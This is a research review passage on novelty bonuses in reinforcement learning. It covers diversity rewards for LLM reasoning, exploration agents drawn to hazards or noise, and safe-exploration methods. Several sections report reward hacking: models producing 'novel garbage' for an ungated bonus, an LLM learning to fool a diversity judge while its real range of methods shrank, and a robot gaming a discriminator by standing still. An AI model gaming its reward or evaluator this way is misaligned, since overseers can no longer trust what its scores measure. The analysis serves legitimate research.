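ExTra uses a k-NN cosine bonus with k = 1. The bonus for a correct answer is one minus its highest cosine similarity to any of the other correct answers in its group or up to six earlier correct answers to the same problem. Wrong answers get a bonus of zero. Hu and colleagues add the bonus to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the rewards, so it does not change how GRPO scales correctness.

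This raised the average pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B on six mathematics benchmarks by 4.0 points over GRPO and its pass@16 by 4.2 points. The full method also restarts hard problems from promising partial answers, chosen by how confident the model was while writing them. Hu and colleagues kept this restart step fixed while comparing different measures of novelty.

| Novelty bonus | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
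|---|---|---|
| none | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| improbability under the model | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| new four-word sequences | 51.0 | 68.2 |
| sentence embeddings | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Rewarding new word sequences produced three of the four points gained in pass@1 but only three of the eight gained in pass@16, so embeddings seem to detect something useful that a simple comparison of wording misses.

### What a correctness gate prevents

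ExTra and the explorer both use a correctness gate, which gives the novelty bonus only to right answers. Without the gate, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. With Punjwani and Goldblum's weight of 0.5, a right answer with a novelty of 0.2 would score 1.1, and a wrong answer with a novelty of 5 would score 1.5. They found that giving the bonus to all answers made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward by generating "novel garbage".

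Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested the effect of limiting a diversity bonus to correct answers. Their method, DIVER, rewards differences in wording or equations. Giving the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, severely reduced accuracy and made answers extremely long. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems.

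These failures occurred despite a theorem in the same paper that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The usual proof requires the added term to be zero at the end of an episode. In DIVER, the total bonus is the diversity of the finished answer, so the bonus can change which answer scores best.

An upper limit on the bonus can partly replace the gate. Tuyls and colleagues' reward formula has no gate, but their training bonus includes the answer itself in A and so always lies between 0 and 1. With a weight below 1, every right answer still gets a higher reward than every wrong one. The two designs differ when every answer in a group is wrong. The ungated bonus then rewards the most unusual wrong answer, which might lead towards a solution or only towards nonsense. The gated bonus gives no signal on these problems, where the model most needs to explore, so ExTra restarts them from partial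 answers.

The gate doesn't limit the bonus's effect on right answers. When the ExTra researchers made their bonus five times as strong, average pass@1 fell to 41.6, compared with 48.0 without the bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum's direct bonus also had a gate, and the model still lost general ability. In their experiments, the bonus typically made the written reasoning support the final answer less well, which a check of the final answer alone cannot detect.

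Creative writing has no such check. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction, with rewards from a judge using a fixed checklist. The reward rose steadily, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve. A gate based on such a judge would let through whatever the judge wrongly approved.

### New reasoning or new wording

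Even a perfect gate does not determine whether two correct answers differ in method or only in wording. Hu and colleagues prove that the ExTra bonus counts newly discovered methods, but they assume that two answers have a cosine similarity of 1 if they use the same method and 0 if they don't.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested how far real embeddings are from this ideal. Human annotators judged whether 80 pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, meaning the same mathematical tools, set-up and point of view. The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs. The researchers then reworded solutions without changing the approach, for instance by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These small edits pushed solutions with the same approach farther apart than original solutions with different approaches, whether distance was measured by word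 overlap or by cosine distance from a text encoder with 8 billion parameters.

This is difficult partly because correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions. In the median problem, about 61% of the words overlapped. Existing measures could usually distinguish four solutions that used one approach from four that used two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three.

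Lee and colleagues also trained models with several diversity rewards and counted the distinct approaches in 16 correct answers, using a language-model judge that agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs. DQO rewards distance between embeddings.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
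| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

None of the three rewards preserved the original range of approaches, and on the larger model all three did worse than plain GRPO. About 81% of DIVER's gain in textual diversity came from greater variety among answers that used the same approach. On the smaller model, rewarding new wording still raised pass@32 from 64.4 to 65.9. Better pass@k, the main evidence for ExTra and for Tuyls and colleagues' method, therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned more ways to solve a problem.

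The opposing view is that embeddings represent meaning and so separate a paraphrase from a change of strategy. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this view to defend a bonus that counts transitions in the reasoning, and reports a correlation of 0.57 between the bonus and an embedding-based diversity score. That correlation supports the bonus only if embeddings do separate strategies, and Lee and colleagues' paraphrases cast doubt on this.

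Punjwani and Goldblum have better evidence. They grouped answers with a classifier trained to recognise whether two solutions use the same approach. The number of groups per answer was 0.096 after DAPO, 0.120 for a student after one round and 0.143 after several. The variety of four-word sequences fell between one round and several, so new wording probably does not explain the rise from 0.120 to 0.143. However, the count includes wrong answers. The students also learned from explorers with an RND bonus, so the result is not evidence for the k-NN version.

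A bonus can also change reasoning without using embeddings. Maniparambil and colleagues rewarded correct answers containing tokens to which a frozen copy of the model assigned low probability. Backtracking returned to its level before reinforcement learning, tentative ideas recovered to about 60% of their earlier level, and pass@32 on the hard problems rose from 29% to 36%. On the 16 problems that only this model solved, characteristic sequences of trying and abandoning ideas appeared in 3 of 24 successful answers and 8 of 488 failures. The sequences were much more common in successes, but most successes contained none.

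Lee and colleagues tested a separate text encoder, so their paraphrase result may not apply to hidden layers. Running the same paraphrases through the layers used by Tuyls and colleagues and by Punjwani and Goldblum would test this directly. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a method for making hidden activations more diverse, but acknowledges that this does not necessarily make the reasoning more diverse.

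Rewarding different approaches directly has not worked either. Lee and colleagues used a language model as a judge to group correct answers by approach during training, and gave higher rewards to answers in small groups. The number of approaches fell by 18% over training according to that judge, and by 38% according to a second judge not used in training. The trained model had learned to write answers that the first judge classified as different, while its range of methods shrank.

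## Observed behaviour: agents drawn to danger, noise and trivial variation

Most of the experiments so far scored agents by reward or coverage. Some researchers also watched what their agents did and saw behaviour that nobody had intended. The behaviour itself is usually clear, but the explanations for it are mostly conjecture, and the researchers tend to present them that way.

### Skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges

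The best-known case comes from Burda and colleagues' work on RND. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent often collected all the task rewards it could get reliably and then kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

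The researchers tentatively suggest that the agent is drawn to danger because dangerous states are hard to reach. Its past experience may contain few of them, so a network trained on that experience would predict them poorly. A plot of the bonus over one episode fits this idea. Many of its spikes match events in the game, and the researchers label eight as narrow escapes from an enemy and four as the loss of a life.

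The plot shows that the bonus was high near danger in that episode, but not that rarity was the reason. The skull moves, so its position and the agent's combine to produce many different images, and the agent may have been seeking that variety rather than danger. Replacing the skull with a harmless object that moves in the same way would distinguish the two explanations, but Burda and colleagues did not try this. They also did not count deaths, and the agent is unharmed whenever it clears the skull.

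The training also gave the agent little to lose by dying. Burda and colleagues stopped counting future task reward at "game over" but let future novelty bonuses carry on into the next game. They defend this with an imaginary player, Alice, who attempts a risky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If failure made her future worth exactly zero, she might be too cautious, when she would really lose only the time it takes to replay the dull opening. By the time the agent was jumping over skulls, it had few further task rewards to expect, so dying would mainly have meant replaying the opening. The choice was reasonable, since agents trained without task reward found more rooms this way.

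The skull report supports the idea that rare states attract an agent, but it is not evidence that a metric can make dangerous states attractive, because RND does not use nearest-neighbour distances.

### Conjectures about Pitfall!

*Never Give Up* uses nearest-neighbour distances and multiplies its episodic bonus by a factor from RND. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a simple version of the agent with and without that factor, three times each.

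| Game | Average score with the RND factor | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,700 | 3,000 |
| Pitfall! | 9,400 | 15,200 |

They suggest three reasons the factor might hurt in Pitfall!. Many rooms look alike, so the agent gets little reward for entering a new one. An on-screen timer keeps changing the image, so a single room produces many apparently new states. RND agents also tend to keep interacting with danger, which is present in every room.

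These are all conjectures. The scores without the factor varied by about 9,400 between runs, so the difference in Pitfall! could be chance. Covering up the timer would have been an easy way to test whether it matters. If it does, it probably acts through RND, which receives the whole image, because inverse dynamics does not train an encoder to represent a clock that runs whatever the agent does. The full agent, which included the RND factor, still explored an average of 46 rooms per episode.

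### Noisy televisions

The noisy-television problem began as a thought experiment about an agent rewarded for being surprised. In front of a screen of random static, the agent would never run out of surprises. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, an agent that exactly maximises surprise makes the same mistake as the count-based agent. It keeps the random display and skips the inspection for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

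Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. They rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next embedding as well as for reaching the last room. The agent typically learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television. Adding the television drastically slowed learning with both a random encoder and an inverse-dynamics encoder, though some runs eventually succeeded.

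An environment can contain such a trap by accident. In the RND experiments, an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random times, so at a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. Its average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent.

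Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found another trap in 3D mazes where the agent carried a gun. An agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which also rewards prediction error, learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. When they removed the fire action, the agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. From videos, they guess that a small movement changes the view most when the agent is close to a wall. They measured the area each agent covered without any task reward, averaged over 30 runs.

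| Bonus | Area covered | Area covered without the fire action |
|---|---|---|
| prediction error | 72 | 87 |
| none | 191 | 217 |
| steps needed to reach the state | 475 | 492 |

The prediction-error bonus was much worse than no bonus. The bonus in the last row uses a network to estimate whether the agent could have reached its current view within a few steps of any view in its memory of the episode. The view after a shot is one step from the view before it, so firing earns nothing extra. The comparison is good evidence for a bonus based on temporal distance, but it isn't a clean test of the metric, because it also replaces prediction error with a distance.

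Burda and colleagues designed RND to avoid noisy televisions. The network the agent has to copy is fixed, so its output for a given image is never random. But a television that keeps showing new images keeps giving the copy inputs it has not trained on. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time. The RND bonus was highest for the television's images, and an agent with that bonus did no better at finding its goal than one with no bonus.

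*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares RND with SGCRL, an agent that learns to reach a given goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the room with the television as SGCRL did. It also visited 91% of the 371 possible states, compared with 36% for SGCRL, but some of this extra coverage came from watching the television, because its noise counts as part of the state. The television lowered the success rate only modestly, by about 11% for RND and 8% for SGCRL.

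Distance-based bonuses can also fail. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested several bonuses on Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley in which the state consists only of the car's position and speed. In the noisy version, the agent can choose an extra action that freezes the car and replaces its state with random numbers. The table gives the share of the state space each agent covered, averaged over five runs. ETD is the temporal-distance bonus of Jiang and colleagues, and EME is another bonus based on a learned metric.

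| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| ETD | 82% | 54% |
| EME | 89% | 32% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| prediction error with an inverse-dynamics encoder | 91% | 13% |
| improvement in prediction (their own method) | 77% | 67% |

The extra action stops the car, so even an agent that isn't drawn to random numbers loses time whenever it picks that action by accident. This accounts for part of each drop, but the large differences between the bonuses are harder to explain this way.

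The inverse-dynamics result is surprising because the same type of encoder let *Never Give Up* cope with the flickering walls of Random Disco Maze. The results probably differ because the wall colours changed whatever the agent did, whereas the random numbers in the noisy Mountain Car appear only after one particular action. Recognising the numbers helps to predict that action, so training tends to make the encoder represent them.

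ETD had also worked in an earlier test, in which Jiang and colleagues added noise to every observation. Hou and colleagues then tested ETD on images of handwritten digits. One transition always led from a 0 to the same 0, and another led from a 1 to a random digit between 2 and 9. ETD's bonus stayed higher for the random transition throughout. Added noise leaves the underlying view in place, so the network can still match it with earlier views, but a completely random image gives the network little to match. EME had a similar weakness in the Atari game Space Invaders. It was the best of the tested bonuses on the normal game, but scored nothing once an idle action replaced the screen with a random photograph.

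### Standing still in a hundred poses

Variation can trap an agent even when it isn't random. Belikov argues that an agent rewarded for controlling its surroundings might get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, saw something similar in a simulated four-legged robot, which moved its own joints rather than a switch.

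Cui and colleagues trained a robot to perform 100 different skills. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from the robot's motion which skill it is performing, and the robot gets more reward the more probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill. They kept this type of reward but changed the discriminator's input. They then ran every skill for 20 seconds and measured how much of the range of speeds, turning rates and body tilts the robot had covered.

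| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| speed and turning rate | 42.9% |
| speed, turning rate and tilt | 49.6% |
| all of these plus joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| three discriminators: one for speed and turning rate, one for tilt, one for the joints | 58.7% |

Reward rose fastest with the single discriminator that had all the data, but coverage was lowest. Most of the skills from this discriminator were standing still in different poses.

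With 100 equally likely skills, the diversity reward can be at most log 100 = 4.6 per time step. A robot that holds a recognisably different pose for each skill earns the full 4.6 without walking. It also avoids most of the penalties that Cui and colleagues apply for motor effort, jerky movement and collisions. When the reward is the average of scores from three discriminators, standing still earns nothing from the one for speed, and different leg positions alone earn only about 1.5.

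The coverage score slightly exaggerates the failure because it omits joint angles, the only thing these skills varied. But the robot was standing still. This shows fairly cleanly that the choice of inputs decides which differences an agent produces, though the reward comes from a discriminator rather than from nearest-neighbour distances.

### When a metric could pull an agent into harm

A nearest-neighbour bonus could draw an agent into a hazard if three conditions hold together:

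- The agent's memory contains few hazardous states.
- The encoder places those states far from ordinary ones.
- The harm does not end the episode, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus.

Hazardous states are likely to be rare at first, since an untrained agent may not get far enough to reach many. If k = 1 and the memory is permanent, a single accident makes that spot familiar. An agent like *Never Give Up* starts each episode with an empty episodic memory, so the same hazard can look new every time.

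How far away the encoder places a hazard depends on what the hazard looks like. A robot lying on its back produces a very different image from one standing up, but a gas leak may not change the image at all, in which case the bonus would neither attract the robot nor warn it. An encoder that stretches distances around a hazard can also make it look far rarer than it is, especially if the encoding has many dimensions.

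### What it costs to end an episode

The last condition matters a great deal, as a short calculation shows (it does not come from the cited papers). Suppose an ordinary step earns a bonus of b and the discount factor is 0.99, the value *Never Give Up* uses for its most exploratory policy. The agent's expected future is then worth

b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = b / (1 − 0.99) = 100b.

If a fatal step ends the episode, the agent collects the bonus for that step and loses all later bonuses. The step is therefore worth taking only if its bonus is more than 100 times the bonus for an ordinary step. With a bonus of log(1 + ρ) and ordinary states 0.1 from their neighbours, the fatal state would have to be about 13,800 away.

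Raising distances to a power can remove this protection. With Liu and Abbeel's exponent of 15, an agent whose ordinary states were 0.1 apart would gain by dying to reach a state only 1.8 away.

The agent also loses less by dying if it restarts afterwards and its future bonuses still count, as in the RND experiments. The next table assumes that the agent earns nothing on familiar ground and then returns to its ordinary bonus.

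| What follows the harm | Loss, in ordinary steps of bonus |
|---|---|
| the episode ends and nothing afterwards counts | 100 |
| a restart, then 300 steps over familiar ground | 95 |
| a restart, then 50 steps over familiar ground | 39 |
| a restart, then 10 steps over familiar ground | 10 |
| the agent carries on earning where it is | 0 |

Agents do often learn to stay alive, and even those that failed to explore Random Disco Maze did. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death was "just another transition". Their agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to an opening they could already predict. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life restores the wall of bricks to its starting pattern.

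This caution depends on the bonus being positive. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent with negative rewards will try to end the episode as soon as possible. Under a pure log ρ bonus, a distance of 0.1 gives a reward of −2.3 per step, so ending the episode would avoid a total of −230. The "+1" inside the logarithm prevents this. A constant can therefore determine whether an agent tries to survive, even if it makes no difference to the best policy when every episode has the same length. Savinov and colleagues set such a constant deliberately, and recommend a higher value when episodes can vary in length.

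If the simulation keeps running after a robot falls over, the robot loses nothing by falling, and its legs can now take up many positions it has never recorded. It may therefore gain by staying down and looking for new ones. This is a prediction, as Cui and colleagues do not report falls.

### A gridworld with lava and ice

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) counted deaths. Their grid contains lava, which ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent cannot control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner and has to pass a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. In the first experiment, the agent's state was only its position and the direction it faced, and it trained for 10,000 steps in each of five runs.

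The comparison covered three intrinsic rewards. Novelty is the negative log of a state's share of past visits, the same reward that follows from maximising entropy. Information gain is the expected improvement in the agent's model of what its actions do. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines the next state.

The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to learn the unpredictable behaviour of the ice. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed in its starting state, so it never died but hardly explored. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two made more discoveries per death than with either reward alone. It explored most of the grid and avoided places it could not control once it had recognised them.

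Ending the episode did not prevent these deaths, because the agent was only risking death. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 5% chance of slipping into lava reduces the agent's expected bonus by only about five ordinary steps' worth. A patch of ice is worth the risk if it gives a larger bonus than that.

In a second experiment, Mantiuk and colleagues used DreamerV3, an agent that learns its own embedding from images, and trained it for a million steps. The general pattern was similar, but adding information gain to empowerment helped less. They then trained it in four simpler grids, where the novelty reward led to the least varied observations and actions. The learned embedding kept changing in a few of its dimensions, so the agent could collect the novelty reward without going anywhere new. Of these observations, this one comes closest to showing an agent being rewarded for trivial variation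 because of its learned representation, although that reward counts visits to discrete embeddings and does not measure distances.

No published experiment appears to change only the distance metric and count harmful events. Mantiuk and colleagues counted deaths with both hand-made and learned states, but when they switched to learned states they also changed the learning algorithm, the agent's input and the length of training. Their main comparison is between kinds of motivation, so it cannot show whether a different distance metric would have kept the novelty-seeking agent out of the lava.

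## Trials of safety constraints and human preferences on exploring agents

Designers have tried two ways to keep an exploring agent out of danger. One leaves the novelty bonus unchanged and limits harm through a separate cost signal. The other changes the reward so that the agent earns less for novelty that people dislike.

### Maximum entropy under a cost limit

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, write the first approach as an optimisation problem. Let λ(s, a) be the share of time an agent spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let c(s, a) be the cost of doing so. The agent should

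maximise H(λ) subject to Σ λ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ c_max.

Their penalty method turns the limit into a price. Let v be the amount by which the average cost exceeds c_max, or zero if it doesn't. The algorithm minimises −H(λ) + βv², where β is a positive weight. The slope of this expression with respect to λ gives the reward for each step, up to a constant:

−log λ(s, a) − 2βv·c(s, a).

While the agent stays within the limit, v is zero and it receives the ordinary entropy reward. Once it exceeds the limit, each step that counts toward the limit loses reward in proportion to the excess. An agent that could gain entropy by breaking the limit therefore settles slightly above it. A larger β reduces the remaining excess but slows training. In a small grid world, training took about 2,200 epochs with β at 0.005 and 10,000 with β at 100.

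For finite sets of states and actions, Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within any chosen margin of both the best entropy and the safety limit. Earlier guarantees covered only averages over training, in which a safe policy can cancel out an unsafe one. Halving the margin requires about 64 times as many trajectories under the proof, but the experiments worked with far fewer than it requires.

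In the main experiment, a cart slides along a rail with a pole attached. To cover many angles and speeds, the agent has to swing the pole up, which requires room for the cart to move. The agent incurs a penalty equal to the distance the cart strays beyond 2 units from the centre. The researchers estimate the density of visits by fitting 16 bell curves rather than by using nearest neighbours. They compared their method with an earlier one that adjusts the weight of the penalty in a separate step. The table reports results from the last 500 of 3,000 epochs in five runs.

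| Share of late policies that | Penalty method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| exceeded the limit by at most 0.01 | 94% | 53% |
| exceeded the limit by at most 0.1 | 97% | 70% |
| kept the pole up for more than 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

The earlier method's policies kept crossing the limit in both directions. The table leaves out the first 2,500 epochs, when the agent was still learning how the cart moves, and Wolf and colleagues don't report the total number of violations in that period. Their later policies moved closer to the edge of the permitted range because the extra room let them swing the pole up faster. An agent that maximises entropy under a limit tends to use all that the limit allows.

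*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) uses nearest neighbours. Its method rewards teams of agents for the estimated entropy of their observations while they obey safety limits. The paper argues that rewarding random actions is a poor way to explore when those limits are strict.

### A safety critic on a real robot

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot for five hours in the real world. Their method, URSA, uses an encoder to compress the robot's joint angles and torso height into two numbers. It stores 4,096 of these pairs as points in a repertoire of possible skills. For each new point, the algorithm deletes whichever point is closest to its nearest neighbour, so the repertoire spreads out. The robot then picks targets near the stored points and learns to match them, on average, while walking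 forward.

URSA guards against falls in two ways. It keeps states in which the robot isn't upright out of the repertoire, and it uses a critic network to predict the future cost of each skill. The cost at each step is 0.7 minus a score for being upright. When the predicted total rises above zero, training puts more weight on staying upright and less on speed and variety.

This cost is negative whenever the robot stands up well, so good steps can offset bad ones. If the score runs from 0 for a fallen robot to 1 for an upright one, a skill could spend 30% of its time on the ground and still average a cost of zero. In a second experiment, where the skills were target speeds, Grillotti and colleagues used a cost that never drops below zero, so good steps could not offset bad ones. A critic can also underestimate costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for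 Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that correcting this error significantly reduced violations during learning.

In simulation, URSA's skills covered about four times as wide a range of average joint angles as those of two comparison methods. On the real robot, it coped best with three of five kinds of damage. The trial shows that a real robot can learn varied gaits with URSA in five hours. It doesn't show how many falls the critic prevented, because Grillotti and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell and didn't test URSA without its critic as a comparison method.

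### What a guarantee of no violations assumes

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, prove a much stronger result. Their agent explores without a reward and must then be able to find a near-optimal policy for any reward. It is given the cost of every action in every state and one safe policy, the baseline, whose expected cost per episode is below the limit τ by a margin κ.

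The method, SWEET, learns a model of the environment and calculates an upper bound on the model's error for each policy. It allows a policy only if the predicted cost plus the error bound is no more than the limit τ. At first, the agent runs only the baseline policy. As the model improves, more policies qualify, and the agent always runs the allowed policy with the largest error bound. With high probability, every policy it runs is within the limit.

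In the proof, an agent restricted to safe policies can still learn enough about the rest of the environment by mixing policies. If it follows the baseline in most episodes and a risky policy in a few, its expected cost can stay below τ while it gathers information about the risky policy. "Zero violations" therefore refers to expected cost. If an accident costs 1 and τ is 0.01, a policy that causes one accident in 100 episodes counts as safe.

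With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a target error of ε, exploration without a safety limit needs on the order of HS²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. Safe exploration needs at most

(HS²A/Δ²)(1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where Δ is the gap between τ and the lowest achievable expected cost. The dependence on ε is the same, which is why Huang and colleagues say that safety costs almost nothing extra. But Δ can't be larger than τ. With τ at 0.01, the factor 1/Δ² is at least 10,000. This is an upper bound, so the real requirement may be smaller, but the "nearly no additional" in the title fits loose limits better than strict ones.

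Huang and colleagues point out that an agent with no prior information cannot guarantee zero violations. Later work still needs a substitute for that information. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a set of policies already known to be safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits a bounded total of violations in an initial phase, after which exploration is safe with high probability. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, which requires a complete rule for what is permitted in every state.

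### Making the mistakes in simulation first

A simulator can supply the missing knowledge. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety policy only to avoid failure, starting from many different situations. This takes at least 2 million simulated steps, during which failures don't count. They then train a second policy to reach randomly chosen positions. They assume that physics is the same everywhere, so that balance learned in one place carries over to another.

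At each step of the second phase, critics estimate how long the safety policy would take to bring the agent back to a stable state, averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes. In the cart-pole task, the safety policy takes over when the estimate exceeds 70 steps and hands back control when the estimate falls below 30. A mistake is any event that ends the episode, such as the pole tipping too far.

| | Cart-pole | Simulated drone |
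|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Exploration steps per run | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Mistakes in the worst run | 27 | 7 |
| Mistakes in the best runs | 0 | 0 |
| Goals reached | about 70%, against 98% without the safety policy | almost as many as without it |

The agents without a safety policy made far more mistakes. Setting both cart-pole thresholds to 30 steps eliminated mistakes in every run, but the agent reached very few goals. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on the quality of the first phase. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three exploration runs, while another led to more than 25 in one run. In the cart-pole failures, the safety policy had taken over too late, and its critics' estimates typically differed widely beforehand, which suggests that it had rarely been trained in such states.

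The safeguard also depends on a metric, the number of steps between a state and stability. That number is infinite for an unrecoverable state, but a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it tends to assign a finite number, which makes the state look recoverable. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore added a second measure of danger, based on how close the state variables would come to their limits. In both environments, the version that made the fewest mistakes used both measures to decide when to switch.

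*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) shows that too little prior data can prevent a safety-constrained agent from completing its task. The agent learns the boundary of a safe region from recorded examples, which have to include deliberate violations. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, an agent that had to steer around a block failed to reach its goal. Its estimate of the safe region shrank until the agent stayed at the start. Discarding the records of unsuccessful episodes reduced the requirement to 25 demonstrations. In one experiment, the researchers used one agent's unsupervised exploration to generate the violations from which another agent learned.

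### Rewarding the novelty that people prefer

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, take the second approach. Their method, HaSD, presents pairs of short trajectories and asks which is better. A network learns a reward r from the answers. If the rewards along the two trajectories add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

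exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂).

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 73%. The agent's reward for a step from s to s' is then

α·r(s, a) + (φ(s') − φ(s))·z.

The second term is METRA's skill reward, but with the embedding φ limited by straight-line distance, as in LSD. The weight α sets how much human preference counts. It is zero at the start of training because the reward network would learn little from comparisons of clumsy movements. The reward therefore does not discourage hazards during that period.

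Most experiments replaced the human with a formula that gave higher scores to trajectories that travelled far from the start and avoided hazards. In a circular room with four hazardous areas, LSD's skills covered the whole room, hazards included, while HaSD's avoided the hazards and still covered most of the rest. Raising α made the skills safer but reduced their coverage. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD was about as safe as LSD. The researchers also spent an hour making 1,400 comparisons themselves, which gave similar but noisier results.

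A controller was then trained to reach random goals by combining the learned skills, without information about where the hazards were. SMERL learns preferred behaviour first, then diversifies it.

| Skills from | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD nearly halved the safety cost, and its success rate was only one percentage point lower. SMERL was even safer, but its skills covered too little of the room to reach many goals.

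The Hazard-Room trial used five simulated robots in a square room with four hazards. With both Point and RaceCar, HaSD covered less ground than LSD but was much safer. With the other three, including both legged robots, LSD failed to learn useful skills and stayed fairly safe because it hardly went anywhere. HaSD relied mostly on the learned preference with these three.

A distance based on reward treats a loss and an equal gain alike, but the sign matters in HaSD's preference term. Hussonnois and colleagues mention, without giving data, that a negative α can produce skills contrary to human values, and they recommend keeping it positive. This is unsurprising, because the learned reward has to be lower in hazardous areas to steer the agent away from them, and a negative α reverses this, rewarding the agent for going there.

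Other methods obtain human judgements differently. Yang and Moerland (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, use a large pretrained model to score states and multiply the skill reward by a weight based on the score. A state with zero weight earns no reward, however novel it is. If the preference were added to the reward instead, a large enough novelty reward could outweigh it. They report that their agents learned to avoid hazardous areas and to stop flipping and rolling. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) replaces comparisons with labels for kinds of behaviour, such as walking or jumping. *COLLIE* (2026) uses a few human labels to guide exploration in an embedding organised by meaning.

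### What a constraint leaves to the metric

The main trials differ in what someone had to supply and in whether anyone counted the harm.

| Trial | Needed beforehand | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | a cost for every state | no total | 94% of late policies within 0.01 of the limit |
| Grillotti and colleagues | a score for being upright | no count | no count |
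| Huang and colleagues | all costs and a safe policy | none in expected cost, with high probability | none in expected cost, with high probability |
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | a simulator and a measure of nearness to failure | 0 to 27 per run | no separate count |
| Hussonnois and colleagues | comparisons of trajectories | no count | average cost of 6.7, against 12.0 |

A cost limit protects against one effect of a bad metric. The average cost of a policy depends only on which states it visits, so an encoder can't lower the cost of a labelled hazard. But the encoder still determines where the agent spends the rest of its time. Take the earlier line of states from 0 to 1, where the encoder stretches the last tenth tenfold. Suppose the final 0.02 is a hazard and a constraint limits it to 1% of visits. Spreading the remaining visits evenly over the rest of the embedding gives each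 other region's share.

| Visits | Hazard | Rest of the stretched tenth | Unstretched part |
|---|---|---|---|
| even over the states | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| even over the embedding | 10.5% | 42% | 47% |
| even over the embedding, with the limit | 1% | 47% | 52% |

The limit works, but the agent still spends nearly half its time in a region that makes up 8% of the states. If that region contains a second, unlabelled hazard, the limit makes the agent slightly more likely to visit it, because the agent goes there instead on some of the visits the limit blocks.

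A fixed penalty is less reliable than a limit on the share of visits that go to the hazard. For an agent that maximises entropy over the states, subtracting 0.70 from the reward for each visit to the hazard would hold that share to 1%. With the stretched embedding, the same penalty lets the share rise to 5.5%, and holding it to 1% would take a penalty of 2.45. Wolf and colleagues' method raises the penalty until the share exceeds the limit by only a small amount. HaSD's α is fixed, so the protection it gives can depend on how the encoder scales distances near a hazard.

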